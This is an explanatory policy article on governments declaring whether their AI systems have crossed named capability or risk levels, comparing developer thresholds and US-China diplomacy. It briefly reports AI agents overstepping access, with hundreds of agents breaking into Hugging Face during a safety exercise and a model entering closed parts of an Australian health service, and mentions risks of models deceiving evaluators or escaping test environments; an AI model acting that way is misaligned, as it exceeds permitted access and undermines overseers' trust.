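# Declaring whether a state's AI systems have crossed named capability or risk levels

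## What a threshold declaration is and why it is proposed instead of a count

A threshold declaration is a government's statement that the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in its country have, or have not, reached a named level of capability or risk. The levels are modeled on those of AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sort their models into tiers and promise stronger safeguards for the higher ones. Declaring them to other governments follows the arms control practice of rival states reporting to each other what they hold. The argument for such declarations is that governments with reason to fear each other's AI would learn very little from the number of systems on the other side, which is the figure they would normally ask for.

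Such a declaration would be a confidence-building measure, a usually voluntary step that states take to reduce mistrust or the risk of misreading each other. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas traces the term to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. In that act, 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and let others observe them, all voluntarily. The Stockholm Document of 1986 added provisions for verification, and the Vienna Document of 1990 added annual exchanges of military information and on-site inspections.

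Measures of this kind are easy to agree on. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) point out that these measures can start small, need few parties, and are easy for states to modify or discard. Being easy to discard is also a weakness, because a rival knows that a state can easily abandon such a promise.

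### What a count gives a rival, and why AI systems do not supply it

The annual exchange under the Vienna Document shows what a good declaration can do. Suppose a state reports 300 battle tanks at a garrison. Its rival can compare that number with last year's and with its own tank count, because a battle tank is much the same in both armies. It can also send officers to the garrison to count the tanks. To cheat, the state would have to keep the extra tanks somewhere, along with crews, fuel and spare parts.

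AI systems are harder to count than tanks. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who holds the file can copy it for little more than the price of storage. A country's total could double in an afternoon without changing what the country can do. An inspector who found one copy on a server couldn't tell whether it was the only one.

A count also lacks a clear unit, because one model can run as many agents at once, each a program that carries out a multi-step task on its own. The US broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reported that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. An official reporting the number of systems for that month could truthfully have entered either nearly 700 or only the few models behind them. The number of agents would have fallen to zero once the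 exercise ended.

Even a stable and agreed count would mislead, because models differ so much in ability. A country with two thousand small translation models does not have a thousand times the military capability of a country with two frontier models. Computing hardware is a partial exception, since chips and data centres are physical objects that a state could declare. But a chip count shows only what a country could train or run, and two countries with equal stocks may have models of quite different ability.

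A categorical statement also appeals to the government making it, because "not reached" discloses far less than a table of test results would. Shoker and colleagues observe that states are often reluctant to enter security agreements that demand much transparency about national capabilities. But less disclosure also means that the rival learns less, and most of the difficulties with threshold declarations result from this tradeoff.

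### The parts of a declaration

A usable declaration needs a declaring state, a description of the covered systems, a named level, a date, a claim about confidence and a duty to update. If any of these is missing, the state can make a declaration that is accurate but misleading.

It has to be clear which state is declaring, because companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. A government that makes a declaration takes responsibility for private developers' findings, so it must settle which developers it covers. A firm may have its headquarters in one country and train its models in another. If each government assumes that the other answers for the firm, neither will declare for it.

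Covered systems are the models the declaration applies to. The declaration can include or exclude released models, models used only inside a company, models still in training, military models, and open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A declaration limited to released models could be accurate but omit a much stronger model due for release a week later. A rival would probably most want to know about military models, and a government would probably be slowest to include them.

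A declaration can name either a capability threshold or a risk level. A capability threshold is a described ability, such as substantial help in making a known biological weapon, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. A risk level rates the danger that remains with those safeguards in place. In an example from Shoker and colleagues, a model's ability to produce information about nuclear physics is a capability, and a model's refusal to give details of bomb-building is a safety mitigation. The same model can be high on one scale and low on the other, so the text must state which scale it uses.

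Both governments must also agree on what the level means, which may take years. Puscas cites a precedent from cyber security. In 2013 the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe acknowledged that the lack of agreed terminology was itself a source of misunderstanding. They decided to voluntarily share lists of their national terms and left a common glossary as a longer-term goal.

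A date matters more for AI than for tanks. Shoker and colleagues note that a model's abilities are not obvious after training, and often only later testing reveals new ones. The declaration should therefore give the date of the tests as well as the date of the statement. If a minister announces in September what tests found in March, the finding describes only what was known in March.

The confidence claimed in a declaration shows what kind of evidence supports the word "reached". A developer may have seen a model demonstrate the capability, or it may have made a precautionary finding, which is a decision to treat a model as having reached a level because tests cannot rule it out. A rival planning its response would want to know which.

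Finally, the duty to update sets how often the state must repeat the statement and how quickly it must correct one that is no longer true. Without it, it is hard to tell whether silence means that nothing has changed or that the declaring state would rather not discuss a change.

### Three specimen texts

The texts below are invented. They assume two states have agreed on a "Level B", which a model reaches when it gives a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a known biological weapon.

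A state could issue the following at regular intervals, for as long as it remained true:

> As of 1 March 2027, no covered system of State A has reached Level B. Covered systems are all models that companies or civilian public bodies train or operate on State A's territory, including those in internal use or still in training. This statement does not cover models that the armed forces hold. It is based on tests that developers completed by 15 February and State A's testing institute reviewed. State A has high confidence in the finding for released models and moderate confidence for models in training. State A will issue a new statement by 1 September 2027, and will give notice within 14 days if the finding changes.

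This declaration is a claim about every covered system, so a single exception makes it false. In it, the state also openly acknowledges the largest gap, the military models, which a rival may well look at first.

When the finding changes, the state sends a notice on crossing:

> On 9 May 2027 State A determined that one covered system had reached Level B. This notice replaces the statement of 1 March. The finding is precautionary because tests completed on 2 May did not demonstrate the ability but could not rule it out. State A has moderate confidence that no other covered system has reached the level. The developer is using the model internally and has not released it. State A will report on safeguards within 30 days.

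Here the claim concerns one model and is useful mostly because it is made quickly. The notice does not include the developer's name or a description of the tests, both of which a government might regard as commercially or militarily sensitive.

After that the state needs a form of words for a lasting condition, since it cannot go back to "not reached":

> As of 1 September 2027, at least one covered system of State A has reached Level B. The 1 March definition of covered systems still applies. Developers have placed safeguards on every such system, including filters on biological requests, limits on who may use the model without those filters, and protection against theft of the model file. Based on tests completed by 20 August, State A rates the remaining risk as low, with moderate confidence. State A will issue a new statement by 1 March 2028, and will give notice within 72 hours if a developer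 withdraws a safeguard or finds that one has failed.

This text contains one claim about what the model can do and another about how well the safeguards hold. The two need separate evidence because a reader could accept the first and doubt the second.

The threshold declaration described here combines the levels that developers already use with the practice of arms control. Participants in the 2023 workshop identified other possible AI measures: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, model and system cards, labels that show where content came from, joint exercises to attack and test models, table-top exercises, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations. None of these is a government's statement about the level its country's systems have reached. The closest is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's tests, risks and safeguards. It often contains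 the finding on which a threshold declaration would rest, but a company writes it, and it describes only one model.

For UNIDIR, Puscas drew up another list of tentative ideas, both narrow and broad, and presented it to a group of states in a workshop and a survey. She found growing agreement that AI needs confidence-building measures, but no advanced discussion among governments of what these measures would look like.

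### Where diplomacy between the United States and China stands

The United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI models, have begun to talk, so far mainly about AI incidents. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. After meeting Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the dialogue existed and that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

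A summit in Washington a few days later confirmed both ideas. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House described a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry described the outcomes in similar terms, but used "AI" where the White House used Trump's preferred "super intelligence", or SI (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

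Bessent went a little further in a New York speech on 10 November, covered in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Besides prompt warnings of serious incidents, he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The exchange on testing is more promising for threshold declarations, because a government that does not know how its rival tests models can learn little from the rival's declaration of "not reached". However, this was a US expectation, and China's public summary did not list testing among the subjects, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes.

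Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November but gave no details of their content or timing, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). The military understanding, as Bessent described it, is a promise about conduct and gives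 neither government any information about what the other's systems can do.

It is unconfirmed whether the two delegations met for the talks due in November. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, an essay in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as set for that month. It proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported beforehand, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that both sides had set the session for 27 November.

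Military contacts have also continued. Defence officials from the two countries worked on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The article appeared in early December, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year.

Few analysts expect much more than a threshold declaration soon. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as saying that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Elsewhere, he suggested that cooperation might begin with sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. A periodic declaration of "not reached" would be roughly as limited.

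### Notice of an incident and notice of a capability

The channel agreed in September is for events. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said the two governments would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. That threshold would be based on how serious an event is, whereas the one in a threshold declaration is based on what a model can do. Using the same word for both could easily cause confusion in a negotiation.

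Incident notices are meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asked how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. In such a case, the affected country has its own evidence. When an OpenAI model entered closed parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, investigators could examine servers in Australia, and both OpenAI and Australia later described the breach publicly. A capability finding usually leaves no such evidence abroad, because a developer tests a model in its own offices without affecting anyone else, and only the developer and those it chooses to tell know the result.

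Incident reports can't replace threshold declarations, because a model can reach a dangerous level without causing an incident. A country could report every incident faithfully for years and never mention that its newest model could help make a weapon. Threshold declarations can't replace incident reports either, because a fairly weak model with carelessly granted permissions can cause an incident.

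Crisis channels and half-yearly declarations also fail in different ways. A crisis channel depends on somebody answering during a crisis, and the record is poor. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A half-yearly declaration does not need an immediate reply, but it would be of little help in the first hours of a crisis. Both depend on companies. Triolo said that before Washington and Beijing could notify each other of incidents, each would need a domestic system that obliges its major AI companies to report them. Likewise, a government cannot declare a capability level that its own developers have not disclosed to it.

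## How capability and risk levels are defined

A government needs a definition of "Level B" before it can declare its systems below that level, and so far the most detailed candidate definitions come from companies. In 2023 METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that developers publish the capabilities at which they would strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, piloted the first such policy that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

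The companies worry about much the same dangers, but their levels are not interchangeable because they differ in the details of their wording. To understand a level, a reader needs to know what harm the developer has in mind, whom the model would help, how much help is enough to reach the level, what the developer compares that help with, and whether safeguards count.

### Anthropic's thresholds

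Anthropic first used the term AI Safety Level (ASL) for both a class of model and the safeguards that went with it. In October 2024 the company narrowed the term to the safeguards and described dangerous abilities separately, as capability thresholds. Anthropic (2024) then applied ASL-2 to its current models and kept ASL-3 for higher-risk abilities, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Since fully rewriting its policy in February 2026, the company has used ASLs only for safeguards it already has. For more capable future models, it describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

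Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls these two CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, but not in the policy.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic doesn't specify a baseline, so it is unclear whether the help must exceed what a textbook, a search engine or another company's chatbot provides.

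CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. With only the best AI models of 2023, this team would need to recruit one of the world's top specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. A model reaches the threshold if the team could use it instead of the specialist and get all the way from design to deployment.

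The AI research threshold is the most elaborate, and a model can reach it in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. Or AI progress as a whole could speed up dramatically, for reasons that plausibly involve automated research. Anthropic defines "dramatically" as double the rate of progress. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The rate must also be double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

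Anthropic's remaining threshold concerns systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Because this threshold depends partly on how a model is used, a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

### OpenAI's High and Critical, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

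OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. As OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability could introduce unprecedented pathways. OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

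In biology and chemistry, OpenAI classes a model as High if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. OpenAI measures this assistance against what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole production of a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved.

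Google DeepMind defines its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as levels at which, without mitigations, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets them by tracing the main foreseeable routes to a severe harm and identifying the minimum set of capabilities a model would need. For CBRN weapons, a model reaches "uplift level 1" if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

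All three companies set their chemical and biological thresholds by what the model could do without safeguards. Safeguards are the response to crossing a threshold, so a model rated High stays High even if it has a working filter on biology questions.

The table shows Anthropic's July 2026 wording alongside the OpenAI and Google DeepMind wording that METR collected in December 2025. The cyber rows for OpenAI and Google DeepMind give each company's general test for a level, which applies in every area the company covers.

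| Level | Harm | Who gets help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly help" to make or obtain, and deploy | Not stated |
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Known biological or chemical threats | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create the threat | Tools of 2021 |
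| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to produce that harm in reference scenarios | No generative AI |
| Anthropic CB-2 | New weapons with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Well-resourced teams | Replaces a world-leading specialist from start to finish | Best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Highly dangerous new threats, or full production of a regulated or new biological one | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Enables development, or does all the work | Not stated |
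| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | – | – | – |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Severe harm by existing pathways | Not specified | Significantly increases the risk | Not stated |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Severe harm by new pathways | Not specified | Creates a meaningful risk without precedent | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Severe harm | Not specified | Minimum capabilities that may heighten the risk | Not stated |

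### One model, different answers

CB-1 and OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry look like the closest match in the table. Both are about people with modest training and weapons that already exist, but a model could reach either level without reaching the other.

A model that is good at helping someone obtain and spread an existing pathogen, but poor at helping anyone produce one, could reach CB-1 because Anthropic's wording covers people who "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. The same model might not be High, because OpenAI's wording covers people who create a threat. A model that enables a chemistry graduate to make a known poison in quantities that could kill a few people could be High, because OpenAI's definition sets no minimum scale. It would probably not count as CB-1, because Anthropic requires the potential for catastrophic damage.

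A model can reach either High or CB-1 without reaching the other, so neither a "yes" nor a "no" from a state on High settles whether its models have reached CB-1.

The upper levels differ in a similar way. Suppose a model running a robotic laboratory could produce a regulated pathogen without human involvement. OpenAI would classify the model as Critical, but it would fall outside Anthropic's CB-2, which requires a new weapon. OpenAI could also classify a model as Critical if it enabled an expert to develop a dangerous new agent but couldn't help turn that agent into something that spreads. Anthropic would require the model to replace the missing specialist through to the end of the process.

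The same level name can also mean different things at different companies. On Microsoft's four-level scale, a model is Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known CBRN threat. OpenAI classifies help to novices with known threats as High. A minister who announced that a country had no "Critical" models would have to say which company's definition they were using.

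Two companies could differ most on cyber capabilities. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. If Anthropic had trained an identical model, its scaling policy would have given it no cyber threshold to report against. Anthropic could still have published the test results and restricted access. But a government that based its declaration on each company's own levels would record a crossing for OpenAI and none for Anthropic.

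### Where the wording leaves room

Much of the trouble comes from adjectives such as "significant". Suppose 30 of 100 science graduates complete a set of laboratory tasks using the internet, and 45 of another 100 complete them with an AI model. One assessor could call the model's help significant because 50% more people succeeded with it, while another could disagree because most people with the model still failed. The policy gives no figure that would decide between them, and a state would have a strong incentive to choose the assessor who says the help was not significant.

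A level defined against a baseline can become misleading if the baseline changes. If a developer compares its new model with whatever is freely available at the time, the same model may count as a big help in making a weapon one year and no help the next, because someone has released an equally good model for free. The level would then be recorded as "not reached" even though more people could make the weapon. Meta's thresholds are vulnerable to this problem because they depend on whether its AI would "uniquely enable" a threat. OpenAI avoids it by using a fixed 2021 baseline. But as models improve, nearly every strong model may pass a level measured against a fixed baseline, and the level then no longer helps distinguish between them.

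Some scales mix what a model is capable of with whether it refuses requests. Microsoft's definition, as reproduced by METR, rates a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capability as Low if the model does not respond to questions about CBRN attacks or gives only public information. A model that could give detailed help but refuses would seem to get the same rating as one that has no help to give. The difference matters to a rival government because whoever controls the first model may be able to remove the refusals.

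Specialists use "capability threshold" in different senses. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI experts, defines it in terms of both a model's capabilities and adequate mitigations, and warns that others take it to mean capabilities alone. The survey uses "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the mitigations. Two officials could therefore agree that "no system has crossed the capability threshold" while only one of them is taking safeguards into account.

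A threshold's definition can also change while its label stays the same. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons required a model to "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and the weapons had to threaten damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May, the company replaced this with the specialist test described above. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a record of changes to companies' terms, notes that Anthropic presented the new wording as a clarification.

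The change seems to make CB-2 harder to reach in one respect, because a model must now be able to replace a world-leading specialist rather than give significant help. It also makes CB-2 easier to reach in another, because a weapon now qualifies if its effects would match those of COVID-19, whereas before they had to go far beyond them. Depending on the model, reaching CB-2 may therefore be more or less likely than it was in April. Two statements of "CB-2 not reached", one from April and one from June, would not be directly comparable because they would apply different definitions.

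OpenAI has removed two levels from its scale. Its first framework had Low, Medium, High and Critical, and the second has only High and Critical. In 2024 OpenAI rated its o1-preview model Medium because it could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. That rating has no equivalent on the new scale. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, defends the removed levels. It concedes that Low and Medium may not have triggered anything, but argues that they helped people think about how capable different models were. The removed levels would also help a rival government, because a scale with only High and Critical doesn't distinguish a model just below High from a harmless one.

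Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the framework leaves the required level of assurance open, includes almost nothing about the tests themselves, and does not settle what OpenAI will do about Critical capabilities. A more precise definition of High would not answer these objections, because they concern what has to happen before and after a finding.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

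Until February 2026, an outsider who learned that an Anthropic model had crossed a capability threshold could predict fairly well what the company was bound to do next. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 safeguards sufficed. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic first had to put ASL-3 safeguards in place and complete a further assessment. Anthropic had also committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which could require it to stop.

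Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (24 February 2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add protections while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

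The remaining pledge depends on competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it does. In April it added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

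Opinions differ on how much Anthropic conceded with this change. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, was cautiously favourable. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it says that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep. GovAI welcomes the regular risk reports that Anthropic now promises, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was harsher, calling the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and arguing that if Anthropic had meant its pledge to depend on what others did, it could have written that from the start.

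Both can be right. A promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little, and outsiders benefit from knowing that in advance. But under the old promise, outsiders also knew what would follow once a threshold was "reached". Anthropic's wording for CB-1 was identical in February and July. It closely followed the 2025 threshold but dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and added a requirement of catastrophic potential. A foreign government that checked only the definition would have noticed those differences but missed the larger change in the consequences of reaching the threshold.

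The AI research threshold changed more often. The earlier threshold, AI R&D-4, was about fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Version 3.0 replaced AI R&D-4 with a higher threshold based on large, top-tier research teams. The new working definition was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

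Readers found that definition ambiguous. It could have meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the resulting progress, and doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic chose the second meaning in April. In July it considered a case in which progress would have halved because the easy gains had run out, but AI tools doubled it again and kept the overall pace the same. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might continue without accelerating. It conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

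Each of these revisions has a sensible explanation, and Anthropic logs the changes and keeps the old versions online. But a suspicious government could still conclude that Anthropic raised a threshold because its models were about to reach it, and the log would not be enough to disprove this. A threshold declaration that cites a company's level should therefore give the version and date of the policy, or reproduce the definition in full.

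### Attempts at levels that everyone shares

Governments and scientists have tried to agree on common thresholds instead. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments addressed thresholds in a ministerial statement, and sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish safety policies of the kind METR had proposed. The practice of setting thresholds spread, but each company wrote its own. Schuett and colleagues cited the Seoul documents as signs of growing interest, but found it still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

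Regulators, too, have mostly let companies define the levels. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Requiring an unreached tier makes sense for planning ahead, but it also means that a developer following the code can always truthfully describe some level as "not reached".

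Scientists from China and the West have come closer to a shared text through a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In March 2024 they proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, take actions to unduly increase its own power, or substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. No system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, or to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross any of the other red lines.

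These red lines have some familiar weaknesses as levels for a declaration. "Unduly" and "substantially" are no clearer than "significantly". The red line on seeking power covers what a system does, while the one on cyberattacks covers what it is able to do, so a state could need incident records for one answer and laboratory tests for the other. A system that had crossed the red line on deception could have misled its own designers, so even their honest "no" would not be evidence that it hadn't.

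Six months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) added a lower step called early-warning thresholds, which are capabilities suggesting that a model may cross a red line or come close to doing so. The scientists left the actual thresholds to be set later. A model below them would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to present a high-confidence safety case, a quantitative argument that the system is safe, and states could require independent experts to approve it before further training or deployment. The scientists expected national frameworks to vary, so they asked states to work towards recognising each other's frameworks and making them comparable. An early-warning threshold might suit a threshold declaration better than a red line, because a government could admit to crossing it without admitting that its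 developers had built something unacceptable.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 comes from TC260, a national technical committee on cybersecurity standards. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that it covers the risk of models improving themselves, deceiving evaluators or breaking out of test environments, and recommends that developers validate safety during training. American developers are also concerned about all of these risks. The framework is only guidance, and China's binding rules apply mainly when a company offers an AI service to the public, so they could exclude a model used only internally.

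It is also easier to name a danger than to define the level at which it becomes unacceptable. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, describes the major powers as converging on four concerns: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It also describes a rough consensus on using the amount of computing in training to identify which systems need scrutiny, and includes TC260's framework among its examples. Neither the shared concerns nor the computing measure gives Beijing and Washington a common yes-or-no test of what a system can do.

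### What experts want from thresholds

The survey by Schuett and colleagues, who work at GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD's AI policy group, is the broadest evidence on what a good threshold would look like. In September and October 2024 they asked experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest researchers outside it. Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished the survey. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

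Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56), followed by the view that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43) and leaned against governments setting them alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and others. They wanted thresholds to be internationally harmonised (1.14) and thought a company should notify the government if its model exceeds a capability threshold (1.04).

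The levels that companies use today compare badly with this. Companies write the levels themselves, largely use their own tests to judge whether a system has reached them, and have not harmonised them with other companies' levels.

Respondents were less sure about the form a threshold should take. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical or at least expressed as ranges, the largest neutral share for any statement. They disagreed most about whether to define some thresholds by computing power and whether to use capability thresholds to determine if development pauses. People from companies were less supportive of having a company tell an independent public body that a model had exceeded a capability threshold, averaging 0.5 against 1.33 for everyone else. A government that relies on voluntary reports from its developers should probably expect some reluctance.

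The survey has limits as a guide to diplomacy. The researchers did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied they are. About two-thirds of those who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada, so the support for harmonisation is weak evidence of Chinese views. The answers also date from 2024, before developers had much experience of models near the higher levels.

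### A fixed line or one that moves

Survey respondents wanted thresholds to be enforceable (1.46) and "future-proof" (1.47). The researchers took "future-proof" to mean frequently updated, though they admit that it could equally mean robust enough to survive changes in technology. The two readings call for nearly opposite approaches to drafting an agreement between states.

The Chinese security scholar Liu Chong argues for response levels that change with the risk, instead of a single fixed threshold. For instance, two governments could agree to exchange routine statements while the danger seems low, give faster notice as it grows, and hold urgent consultations when it is high. They would revise which systems call for which response as evidence came in.

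Anthropic's experience gives this idea some support. The company revised its February 2026 definition of the AI research threshold twice by July. If two governments had written the February definition into an agreement, they would have been holding each other to wording that the company had since changed. Safeguards change too. If someone steals the file of a well-protected model, the model may become much more dangerous without becoming more capable, and a fixed capability threshold would not reflect the added danger.

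One objection to levels that can move is that they are harder to hold a state to than fixed ones. If a state declares that none of its models can do X, a rival that finds one doing X has shown the declaration to be false. If the level depends on a current assessment of risk, the accused government can answer that it weighed the evidence differently, or that new safeguards had reduced the risk. The rival would then be disputing a judgement, probably without access to the evidence behind it. A government also has most reason to reassess a level when its own systems are about to reach it.

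The two approaches can be combined, though the result is more complicated. Governments could give each capability description a version and date, change it only by joint agreement, and let the responses vary with the risk. A state that answered "no" in March and again in September would then at least be answering the same question. Each side would still have to decide what to do if a description was plainly out of date and the other side refused to revise it.

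## How a developer decides that a level has been reached

Once two governments had agreed on the wording of a level, someone would still have to decide whether a particular model had reached it. At present, the company that built the model decides. Its staff choose tasks as proxies for the danger, try to get the model's best performance on them, and compare the results with a cut-off. Experts then interpret the results, executives approve a finding, and the company publishes some of its reasoning. A mistake or a convenient choice at any stage affects the finding and any government declaration based on it.

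### From tests to a finding

A developer can't directly test whether its model helps people make a biological weapon, because someone would have to try to make one. Instead, it uses proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that require some of the same skills. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic gave teams two research scenarios, one of them on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders then assessed the reports the teams wrote with the model's help.

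The AI commentator Mowshowitz quotes the mixed results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

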